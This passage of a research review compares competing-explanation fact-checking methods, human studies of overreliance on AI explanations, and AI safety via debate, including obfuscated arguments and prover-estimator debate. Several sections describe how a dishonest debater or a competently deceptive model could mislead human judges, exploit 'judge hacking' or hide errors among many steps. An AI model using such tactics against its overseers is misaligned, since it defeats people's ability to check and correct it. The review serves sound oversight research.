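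The closest published test of the fourth is by Pavlíček and colleagues (November 2026). They took 300 claims from AVeriTeC, of which 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 had conflicting evidence and 45 had too little evidence. Every method received the same evidence, which mixed the fact-checkers' notes on the claim with notes on other claims.

In the two-sided procedure, called a Tribunal, one role proposes findings for or against the claim, and another looks for counter-evidence without reading the first role's output. Both must quote the evidence, and a program checks the quotations. An auditor then assesses what each quotation establishes, without knowing which role proposed it or for which side. The program works out the verdict from the remaining findings, or abstains. The table shows the results with one model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in every role.

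| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One direct verdict | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority of five direct verdicts | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Direct verdict, replaced whenever the Tribunal decides | 195 | about 21,000 |

The Tribunal did badly on its own mainly because it abstained on 132 claims and was never right about conflicting evidence. When it decided, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single judge's definite verdicts. Using it to correct the direct verdict raised the number of correct verdicts by nine, while asking for the direct verdict five times, with the passages in a different order each time, raised it by ten. The 95% interval for the difference between these two methods runs from −4.0 to +3.3 percentage points, so either could still have a modest advantage.

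A larger judge did not help. Qwen 3.5 27B got only 156 claims right with a direct verdict, because it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, while the smaller model did so on 93. Its definite verdicts were slightly more accurate than the smaller model's.

This experiment tests a related procedure, so it does not rule out a benefit from competing explanations. The Tribunal's roles collect quotations instead of making the best case for an assigned label, and its auditor was not trained on labelled claims, although such training mattered a great deal in L-Defense. The experiment does show that a single direct verdict is too weak a baseline.

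Research on debate suggests the same. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) had small language models debate in groups of three for three rounds. The groups beat a single model by 3.3 points on school mathematics and by 6.6 on a broad general-knowledge exam. Both advantages disappeared when the groups were compared with a majority vote among nine independent answers, and the vote beat debate by 2.3 points on common-sense questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was only slightly better than voting on average. These experiments tested general reasoning questions, which the models could often answer alone, so the results may not apply to claims with conflicting evidence.

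The main tests of L-Defense and G-Defense used language models from 2023 and early 2024. Many newer models reason at length before they answer and can consider both sides without a special prompt. Asking such a model for a direct verdict may already provide much of the benefit of comparing two explanations. The model might also judge a pair of explanations far better than ChatGPT did in 2023, which would make training the judge less important.

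No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to settle this by comparing competing explanations with a direct verdict from a reasoning model, using the same evidence and the same amount of computation. Pavlíček and colleagues used recent models but turned their reasoning off. They cite a preprint that compared a single model with five multi-agent systems on questions that required several facts, with equal limits on reasoning tokens. The single model was best or statistically tied for best, and the multi-agent systems became competitive only when the text was heavily corrupted.

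## Does seeing both explanations help people judge?

The small models that gained from a second explanation had trained on more than a thousand labelled claims. Language models without this training usually did worse with two opposing texts than with a single summary. People reading a pair of explanations for the first time also lack this training, so the models' results are a poor guide to how well people will judge.

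Psychology gives some reason to expect that a second explanation will help. People tend to favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias), and a reader who sees only one explanation may come to believe it. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) studied a remedy called "consider the opposite", in which people deliberately think about how the other answer could be right. A second explanation gives the reader some of the reasons they would otherwise have to think of themselves. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a similar approach for AI systems that support decisions, called "evaluative AI", in which the system would offer evidence for and against each hypothesis instead of recommending one.

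### One explanation or two

In 2023, Si and colleagues tested whether seeing both explanations helps people judge claims. They assigned 80 people to five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors had used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other people. The first group saw only the claim, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs. The third saw the claim with ChatGPT's verdict and one explanation for it. The fourth saw ChatGPT's explanations for *true* and *false* side by side, with no verdict. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

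ChatGPT's single explanation gave the correct verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when that explanation was right and when it was wrong. The last column averages the two figures, weighted 78 to 22.

| What people saw | Single explanation right | Single explanation wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 58% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 74% |
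| Single explanation | 87% | 35% | 76% |
| Both explanations | 73% | 56% | 69% |
| Paragraphs and single explanation | 87% | 43% | 77% |

When the single explanation was wrong, people who relied on it did worse than people who had no help. Those who read both explanations were right 56% of the time, which was significantly better than reading only the wrong one (p = 0.009) but not much better than guessing. On claims that the single explanation got right, reading both lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% (p = 0.008).

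Reading the Wikipedia paragraphs worked about as well as reading both explanations, with no significant differences between them. The paragraphs took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 for the single explanation. Adding the single explanation to the paragraphs brought back some of the overreliance, lowering accuracy from 54% to 43% on claims the explanation got wrong.

With every form of help, people judged claims less accurately on average than ChatGPT did. No group reached 78%, the score people would have got by accepting ChatGPT's verdict every time, though they had no way of knowing that this would score higher.

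Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. When shown two explanations, people most often compared how convincing they were (41.8% of answers), which is roughly what the method's designers hope a judge will do. One person wrote that the supporting explanation "seems like it's trying too hard".

In another 26.9% of answers, people noticed that the two explanations agreed. One false claim was that the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had sold for over $100,000. ChatGPT had been assigned to argue for the claim in one explanation and against it in the other, but both mentioned more than one sled, so readers correctly concluded that the claim was false.

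When ChatGPT does argue for the wrong label, readers may be unable to tell from the explanations which one is right. One false claim was that Joe Torre had led the New York Yankees to four World Series championships and ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. Torre ranks fifth. ChatGPT's explanation for *true* repeated that he ranks third, and its explanation for *false* put him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and some readers believed the wrong one. A reader could settle a disagreement like this by checking the Wikipedia article, but not by comparing the quality of the arguments.

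### When two explanations beat one

Whether a second explanation is worth showing depends on how often the single one is right. Let q be that probability. On the figures above, people's expected accuracy is

- 0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) with one explanation, and
- 0.73q + 0.56(1 − q) with two.

Two explanations are better when what they add on wrong cases outweighs what they lose on right ones:

0.21(1 − q) > 0.14q, or q < 0.21/0.35 = 0.60.

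So two explanations beat one only if the single explanation is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right well above 60% of the time, and it was still right 67.6% of the time when the search had missed some of the necessary evidence.

The calculation assumes that the four accuracy figures stay the same when q changes, which is doubtful. People who knew that a system was often wrong would probably trust its single explanation less, which would shrink the advantage of showing both. A stronger model would have a higher q, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot, and it might argue more convincingly for the wrong label.

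The 60% break-even point is also a rough estimate. Each person judged only four or five claims that the single explanation got wrong, so the figures of 35% and 56% are each based on about 70 judgements. The spread between participants gives the break-even point a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

The choice also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong verdict is twice as bad as rejecting a correct one, the gain of 0.21 counts double and the break-even point rises to 75%. At ChatGPT's 78%, showing both explanations would be better if accepting a wrong verdict were at least 2.4 times as bad. Si and colleagues suggest instead showing people the explanation when it is likely to be right and the source paragraphs when it is likely to be wrong, although this requires a good estimate of when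 the model is wrong.

L-Defense chooses which explanations to show the reader, and shows both only when its verdict is *half*. Its developers asked ten volunteers to judge 30 claims from Snopes with and without its explanations, and report that the explanations greatly reduced errors. But most readers of a *true* or *false* verdict would have seen only one side, and no group always saw both. The study therefore shows that L-Defense's output can be more useful than no help, but it doesn't test whether seeing both explanations is better than seeing one. The volunteers also rated its explanations as less misleading than ChatGPT's own, at 1.97 against 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the rating depended on whether an explanation agreed with the correct label, so it partly measures the accuracy of the verdicts.

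### Problems that people could not solve themselves

A reader who knows something about Neptune or baseball can check part of an explanation from memory. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to remove this advantage. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, and recruited people who had finished high school but would struggle to solve them. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and decided whether to accept each answer. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct decision.

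Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also read a case for it, and a third read a case for it and a case against it. A second model wrote these cases. Of the other two groups, one saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering, and the other saw a summary of that trace. "False trust" in the table is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so accepting them at random would give a rate of 50%.

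| What people saw | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Case for the answer | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Cases for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

Palod and colleagues' results are too weak to support their conclusion that, of all the conditions they tested, only showing both cases helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw both cases were exactly as accurate as people who saw the reasoning trace (p = 0.933). The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was also about 21 percentage points in both groups. The groups differed mainly in how willing they were to accept an answer, whether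 right or wrong.

Two of the comparisons favoured showing both cases. People were more accurate than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read only the case for the answer (p = 0.017). These p-values come from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between problems. The raw difference in accuracy was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The researchers made twelve such comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all twelve. The false-trust rates are even less conclusive, because the 95% interval for people who saw both cases (32.2% to 50.3%) includes the rates in all the other groups.

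This experiment also favoured showing both cases, because the AI was wrong half the time. Compared with showing only the case for the AI's answer, adding the case against it led people to reject 11.1 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but also 6.3 points more of the right ones. By the same calculation as for the previous experiment, the two approaches break even when the AI is right 11.1/(11.1 + 6.3), or 64%, of the time. This is close to the earlier 60%, but both estimates are so uncertain that the agreement may be luck. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, showing only the case for its answer would have led to better decisions.

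People's own knowledge seemed to matter too. Accuracy was higher with both cases than with the answer alone among those who said they could not solve a problem (56.7% versus 46.7%), but lower among those who said they knew the answer immediately (61.5% versus 80.0%). The second group was small, so the drop may be due to chance, but a plausible argument against a correct answer could well make someone doubt what they know.

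The case against a correct answer sometimes didn't point to any mistake in the solution. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, the second model only listed mistakes that someone might make, such as treating an even function as odd. It had been prompted only to explain why the answer "might be" incorrect. A model arguing that the answer was definitely wrong might have misled more people.

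Readers rated the one-sided case helpful 83.0% of the time and the two-sided version 72.4% of the time, even though the one-sided case led them to accept more wrong answers. A company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably choose the one-sided case.

### Confirmation bias in oversight

In both experiments, people had little information about how reliable the AI was. But someone overseeing an advanced system will often expect it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation by telling people that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

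In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The model, a 2023 version of GPT, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. For each question, people made a guess, discussed the question with the model, and then gave a final answer. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion.

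The arguments made people follow the model less. On average, the discussion multiplied the odds people gave to the model's answer by about five without the arguments and about three with them. Final answers were correct 73% of the time in the group that read the arguments and 69% in the other group, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. Accepting the model's answer every time would have been right 75% of the time.

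In a further analysis, not planned in advance, Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). They found no matching loss when it was right. If the whole four-point overall lead came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, the lead on those questions would be about 16 points, not far from the 21 points that a second explanation added in the experiment with Wikipedia claims.

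However, people missed most of the model's mistakes. Across both groups, they were right in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the discussion, so people could be right by following it. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that these strategies would not work against a model that made consistent mistakes or deceived people competently.

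The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. The Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (lower is better). This is probably because people who had not read the arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. The result might reverse with a less reliable model.

More time and access to the internet did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 people each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and half also received a GPT-4-written list of things to check. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, again about the same as GPT-4's own 75%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers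 were wrong. Nobody in this study saw arguments for both answers, so the results don't show whether a case for the other answer would have changed how people searched.

People might also do well in such studies because they know things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed it, and concluded that such knowledge had probably contributed. On factual questions, people in that experiment were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. A good strategy may have been to give their own answer when they were sure of it and the model's answer otherwise. This strategy would stop working once the model knew everything its overseer did.

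### Making the evidence easy to read

If the Wikipedia paragraphs were about as useful as two opposing explanations, getting people to read the evidence may matter more than giving them a second argument. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of explanation with the evidence one click away in *Show me the evidence*. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the same study.

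Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with a verdict from Qwen 2.5, a mid-sized language model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, based on where the evidence agreed or disagreed with the claim. A third group got no explanation. Everyone could open two documents the model had used, and then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

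The explanation of uncertainty is the closest of these to showing both sides, because it can list evidence for and against a verdict. It worked poorly in one published example, about the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as its construction used. One document had a headline saying that a professor had *not* said this. The explanation presented the headline as evidence against the claim, but then presented the words it quoted from the claim as evidence in favour. One participant called some of these explanations "very contradictory and confused".

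People used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the three groups. They used 32.1% of the wrong verdicts when given the explanation of uncertainty, 39.5% when given the explanation of the verdict and 35.5% when given no explanation. These figures can't be compared directly with the acceptance rates for the exam problems, because people here could ask for more research without deciding that the verdict was wrong.

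All but three people opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. But the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. Participants also complained that the documents did not name their sources, and some took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

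Links can still affect people's judgments when few people follow them. Kim and colleagues found that adding sources to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and slightly increased agreement with right ones. They also found less overreliance when an explanation contradicted itself. In one example, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures in the explanation put the share at about half. Such contradictions give readers a reason to doubt an explanation without seeing an opposing case, but not every explanation contains one.

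None of these experiments gave people both explanations together with the documents they were based on. That combination could help with a claim like the one about Joe Torre, where the two explanations would show which fact was in dispute and the document would settle it. But it would take longer to read, and people might skip the documents, as many did when they had one explanation.

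## How does the method differ from debate as a way of overseeing AI?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check alone. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and training on the judge's verdicts should make both models better at winning.

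"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday destination. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply brings up something the judge had not considered, and the debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

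Debate rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model that lies will usually lose to an opponent that finds the flaw, and training should push both models towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because language models in 2018 were too weak to test it in words. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% of the time with four. In the debates, one player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel. The judge picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, although the liar could use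 whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

The players could not lie about a pixel, and they were search programs that could try out moves on the judge, not trained models. Some of the gain may also have come from a player choosing informative pixels, since the baseline used random ones.

### Five points of comparison

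| | Competing explanations, as in L-Defense | Debate, as proposed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the writers earn a reward for winning? | No, they only follow a prompt | Yes, training rewards the side the judge picks |
| Do they see and answer each other's arguments? | No | Yes, in turns |
| Do they know more than the judge? | They read evidence the judge does not see, but may be worse at verdicts | Yes, this is the situation debate is meant for |
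| What is the verdict for? | Telling a reader whether a claim is true | Training the debaters |
| Where does the judge's skill come from? | Claims that fact-checkers have already labelled | The judge's own competence, without the correct answers |

The first two rows are connected because training to win encourages any tactic that works on the judge, including misleading ones, and debate relies on the opponent's replies to defeat those. L-Defense doesn't train ChatGPT to win, so the lack of replies is less dangerous. If someone trained the two writers to win but still kept them apart, they could learn to mislead without either exposing the other.

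Debaters may choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one, whereas L-Defense assigns each writer an answer. Many later experiments on debate also assign the answers, because researchers want to find out whether the honest side wins.

The players in the digit experiment saw the whole image, which represented the greater ability of a future AI system. In fact-checking systems, the judge is often more capable than the models that argue. In most versions of ART, a large model judges arguments by smaller ones, and the small judge in L-Defense is better at reaching verdicts than the language model that writes for it.

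The purpose of the verdict affects which mistakes matter most. A reader of a fact-check needs that particular verdict to be right. In debate, the verdicts help train a model that can later answer questions without a debate. Occasional random mistakes by the judge would mostly slow the training, but the debaters would learn to exploit a predictable one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this "judge hacking".

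The most important difference is that the judge in this method relies on labelled examples. L-Defense trains its judge on claims that professional fact-checkers have labelled, and RAFTS gives its untrained judge labelled examples to read. Debate, as a form of scalable oversight, is meant for questions where nobody can supply such labels. When ChatGPT judged L-Defense's explanations without such examples, it did poorly.

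The digit judge had also trained on labelled images, so the 2018 experiment still relied on correct answers. But the judge learned to recognise digits from random pixels before any debate took place, and it never learned which debating moves tended to come from the honest player. Its training stood in for the general competence that a person brings to a debate. Irving and colleagues warn against training judge and debaters together as a test of debate, because this "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time". To save human time, they suggest training a model to predict people's verdicts on debates, so its labels would be those verdicts rather than correct answers.

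A judge trained on settled claims would work on unsettled ones only if the signs of a correct argument were the same in both, and CRAVE's judge lost much of its accuracy just because the evidence was retrieved instead of supplied. A stronger model writing the arguments would change those signs further. A high score on claims from Snopes is therefore weak evidence that a judge could oversee a system whose answers nobody can check.

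### What perfect players could settle

Complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory it takes to solve problems, allows a more exact comparison. In the model, the judge follows a fixed program and must finish in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The table shows what such a judge can decide under different procedures.

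| Procedure | Class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The judge works alone | P | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| One written case for "yes" | NP | Problems where every "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check |
| Two written cases, submitted at once | S2P | Problems where the correct side always has a short case that beats every opposing case |
| One case, then one reply | Σ2P | Problems where the answer is "yes" exactly when some case survives every possible reply |
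| Polynomially many alternating statements | PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

Counting primes shows why many rounds help. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes up to about a billion. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and if these add up to her total, at least one must be false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 30 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some sums and test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that perfect debaters would lead to the right answer.

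The judge doesn't even have to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a problem that a circuit with s components can solve, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 of the bits (zeros and ones) that make up the transcript. For a circuit with a million components, that is about 23 bits. The debaters still have to produce the whole transcript.

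Competing explanations correspond most closely to S2P, short for symmetric alternation in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002), a blog post, describes the class as a courtroom in which two lawyers submit written arguments and neither sees the other's. Let A(x, y, z) be 1 if the judge accepts claim x after reading case y for it and case z against it, and 0 otherwise. A problem is in S2P if it has a polynomial-time judge such that

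- when x is true, there is a y for which A(x, y, z) = 1 whatever z is, and
- when x is false, there is a z for which A(x, y, z) = 0 whatever y is.

*Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) calls these winning cases "irrefutable". Because they exist, S2P lies within Σ2P. If a claim is false, some z beats every y, so no y can beat every z. A claim is therefore true exactly when some y beats every z, which is the condition for Σ2P. The same reasoning with the roles reversed puts S2P inside Π2P, where the side arguing for "no" goes first. Σ2P and Π2P form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further reply adds a level, and the whole hierarchy lies within PSPACE.

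### What one reply can add

An invented example shows how a reply can help. The claim is that Ana, Ben and Carl can all meet at one, two or three o'clock today. It is false, because Ana is busy at one, Ben at two and Carl at three. The judge has time to check only whether one person is free at one of those times. The case for *true* may propose one hour, and the case for *false* may name one appointment.

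Suppose the case for *true* is that everyone can meet at two. An opponent who reads this can reply that Ben has an appointment then. The judge checks Ben's calendar and rejects the claim. Without that reply, the judge would have to choose one of three calendars to check, and would probably miss the problem.

An opponent who writes without seeing the proposal has to guess the hour:

| Proposed hour | Objection: Ana at one | Objection: Ben at two | Objection: Carl at three |
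|---|---|---|---|
| One | *False* wins | *True* wins | *True* wins |
| Two | *True* wins | *False* wins | *True* wins |
| Three | *True* wins | *True* wins | *False* wins |

No single objection wins for *false* against every proposed hour, so the correct side has no irrefutable case. If the proposed hour is random, an objection made without knowing the hour works one time in three, while an objection made in reply to the proposed hour works every time.

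A longer case for *false* could solve this by listing all three appointments. The difficulty returns when there are too many possible proposals to list. A plan with 30 yes-or-no choices has more than a billion versions, each of which might have a different flaw. An opponent who has read the plan only needs to name one flaw in it.

Random choices do not allow simultaneous cases to go beyond this class. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, studied games in which both sides move at once and may randomise. They proved that estimating the value of such a game to within a set margin is as hard as the hardest problems in S2P, and no harder. (Strictly, the result is about a version of S2P that allows some questions to go unanswered.)

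A judge that gives each explanation a score and picks the higher one is closer to a related class, L2P. A later Computational Complexity post, *Complexity Class of the Week* (2026), describes L2P as requiring the judge's rulings to be consistent, meaning that if one argument beats a second and the second beats a third, the first must also beat the third. L2P lies within S2P, and it is not known whether the two are equal. A judge that scores the explanations separately therefore cannot decide more problems than one that compares them freely, at least when the writers are perfect. L-Defense's classifier reads both explanations together, and its rulings do not have to follow such a ranking.

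### What the idealised results leave open

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". Their theorem allows a different judge for each problem, and it does not show that people are good enough judges. A person who already believes a false opening statement may reject every correct reply. Real debaters also have limited computing power, and training may not find their best strategies.

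Checking an answer also differs from training a model to find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a theory of scalable oversight has to include learning, although it calls it "tempting" to infer from the PSPACE result that people could supervise models on such problems.

The S2P result is just as idealised. It assumes that the writer on the correct side finds an irrefutable case whenever one exists, and that the judge applies an exact test to it. In practice, ChatGPT may miss the best case, and the classifier in L-Defense learned its test from examples, so the test may be inexact. Many news claims are also much easier to check than the hardest problems in these classes. A judge who can look up one record, as with the Pelosi claim, needs neither a debate nor an opposing case.

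### Errors hidden among many steps

A debater may be unable to find the error in an opponent's false argument. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. The dishonest side could often build a long argument in which only a few steps were wrong and neither side knew which ones. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

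The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and no factor above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would require locating a factor, which is much harder than running the test. The dishonest debater can then split each range again.

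If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks 20 at random, the chance of finding the error is 2%. The judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest arguments may also have many steps, and a dishonest opponent can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to tell long arguments that contain a mistake from those that do not.

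This greatly weakens the PSPACE result. They conclude that if debaters can compute only in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, where one short written argument convinces a judge who may use random checks. MA lies within S2P, so debate's theoretical advantage over two written cases depends heavily on debaters having unlimited computing power. The S2P result also assumes writers with unlimited computing power, so this comparison does not show that real written cases would do better than real debates.

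*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer can win with limited computation. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be too long to produce even when the model's own computation is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

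Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the step-by-step splitting but no longer require the opponent to find the error. One model, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities:

1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, including how the subclaims depend on one another.
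3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. In the last round, the person's judgement determines whether the prover is right. In earlier rounds, this depends on how the estimator's new probabilities compare with its previous one, so the estimator also loses if they are inconsistent.

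Suppose a false claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and still conclude that the whole claim is false, because one subclaim must be. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and argues that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover gains nothing at this step by hiding the error from both sides.

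A dishonest estimator could misuse this by casting a little doubt on every part of a true claim. The protocol therefore works for true claims only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10. If two thirds of a large set of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4 regardless of the number of studies, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

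Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always get a positive expected reward, and that an estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low. The second guarantee holds even for unstable arguments. However, the protocol also rejects some true claims, such as those whose only available proofs depend on every step. The prover must also know the answers to the subclaims it uses. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

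The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its construction uses the correct answers, so training would have to find one some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so individual verdicts can be wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a newer protocol that is simpler to run and has a worst-case guarantee for the same class of stable problems.

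### Do two static explanations suffer more?

Because the opponent never reads the false case, errors it could easily have found may go unnoticed, along with those that are hard to find. The opponent also cannot say which steps look doubtful or how likely they are to be wrong, so the method has no direct equivalent of prover-estimator debate. If another model read the finished case and rated its steps, that would already be a form of reply.

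Today's fact-checking systems leave little room for obfuscation, though. L-Defense limits each explanation to fewer than 200 words, which is too short for an argument with a thousand steps, and nobody rewards its writers for deceiving the judge. A short case can still rest on a long calculation or search that it does not show. A careful judge could treat the omission as missing support, but a classifier trained on ordinary news claims might not.

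Two written cases can also work well when both are short enough to check in full. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computing power, both sides could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check every step. They also doubt that the RSA-2048 example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge might recognise that the proof behind the quick test is much easier to check than the claim that no factor exists. A judge reading two independent cases could recognise this too.

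The risk would grow if developers trained the writers to win and asked them about subjects that need long arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found no measurable loss on code and logic problems from removing rebuttals. This does not rule out the greater risk, because the critic in that study had read the answer it was criticising, whereas the writers of competing explanations never read each other's work.

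## Does it help to let the two sides answer each other?

In double consultancy, the judge reads two independently written cases, which is nearly the same as comparing two explanations of a claim. Recchia and colleagues liken double consultancy to their own experiment, in which people read a model's arguments for both answers. Debate adds replies, so if everything else stays the same, the difference in accuracy between debate and double consultancy is the effect of the replies.

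### Models trained to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) made this comparison using hard multiple-choice questions about short stories. One model defended the correct answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. Both models had the full story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted, each marked as genuine or not.

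Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, then a second speech after reading both openings. In double consultancy, each side also wrote two speeches but never saw the other side's. The judge read four speeches either way, so any advantage for debate can't come from the number of speeches.

The study had two other conditions. In single consultancy, the judge read one case, which argued for the correct answer half the time. In ensembled consultancy, the judge read the two cases on separate occasions, and the researchers averaged its verdicts. If a judge gives answer A an 80% probability after reading only the case for A, and gives B 70% (leaving 30% for A) after reading only the case for B, the average for A is (80 + 30)/2, or 55%. Averaging corrects for a judge that tends to believe whatever it reads, but the judge never compares the cases directly.

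The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, at first agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 1,611 debates and consultancies that people had judged. It learned from those people's verdicts, about a tenth of which may have been wrong, whereas the judge in L-Defense learned from the correct answers.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. After some training on existing debates, they practised against themselves. At each turn, a debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. They then trained the model towards the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The reward never depended on which answer was correct. Consultants were trained similarly, but with no opponent.

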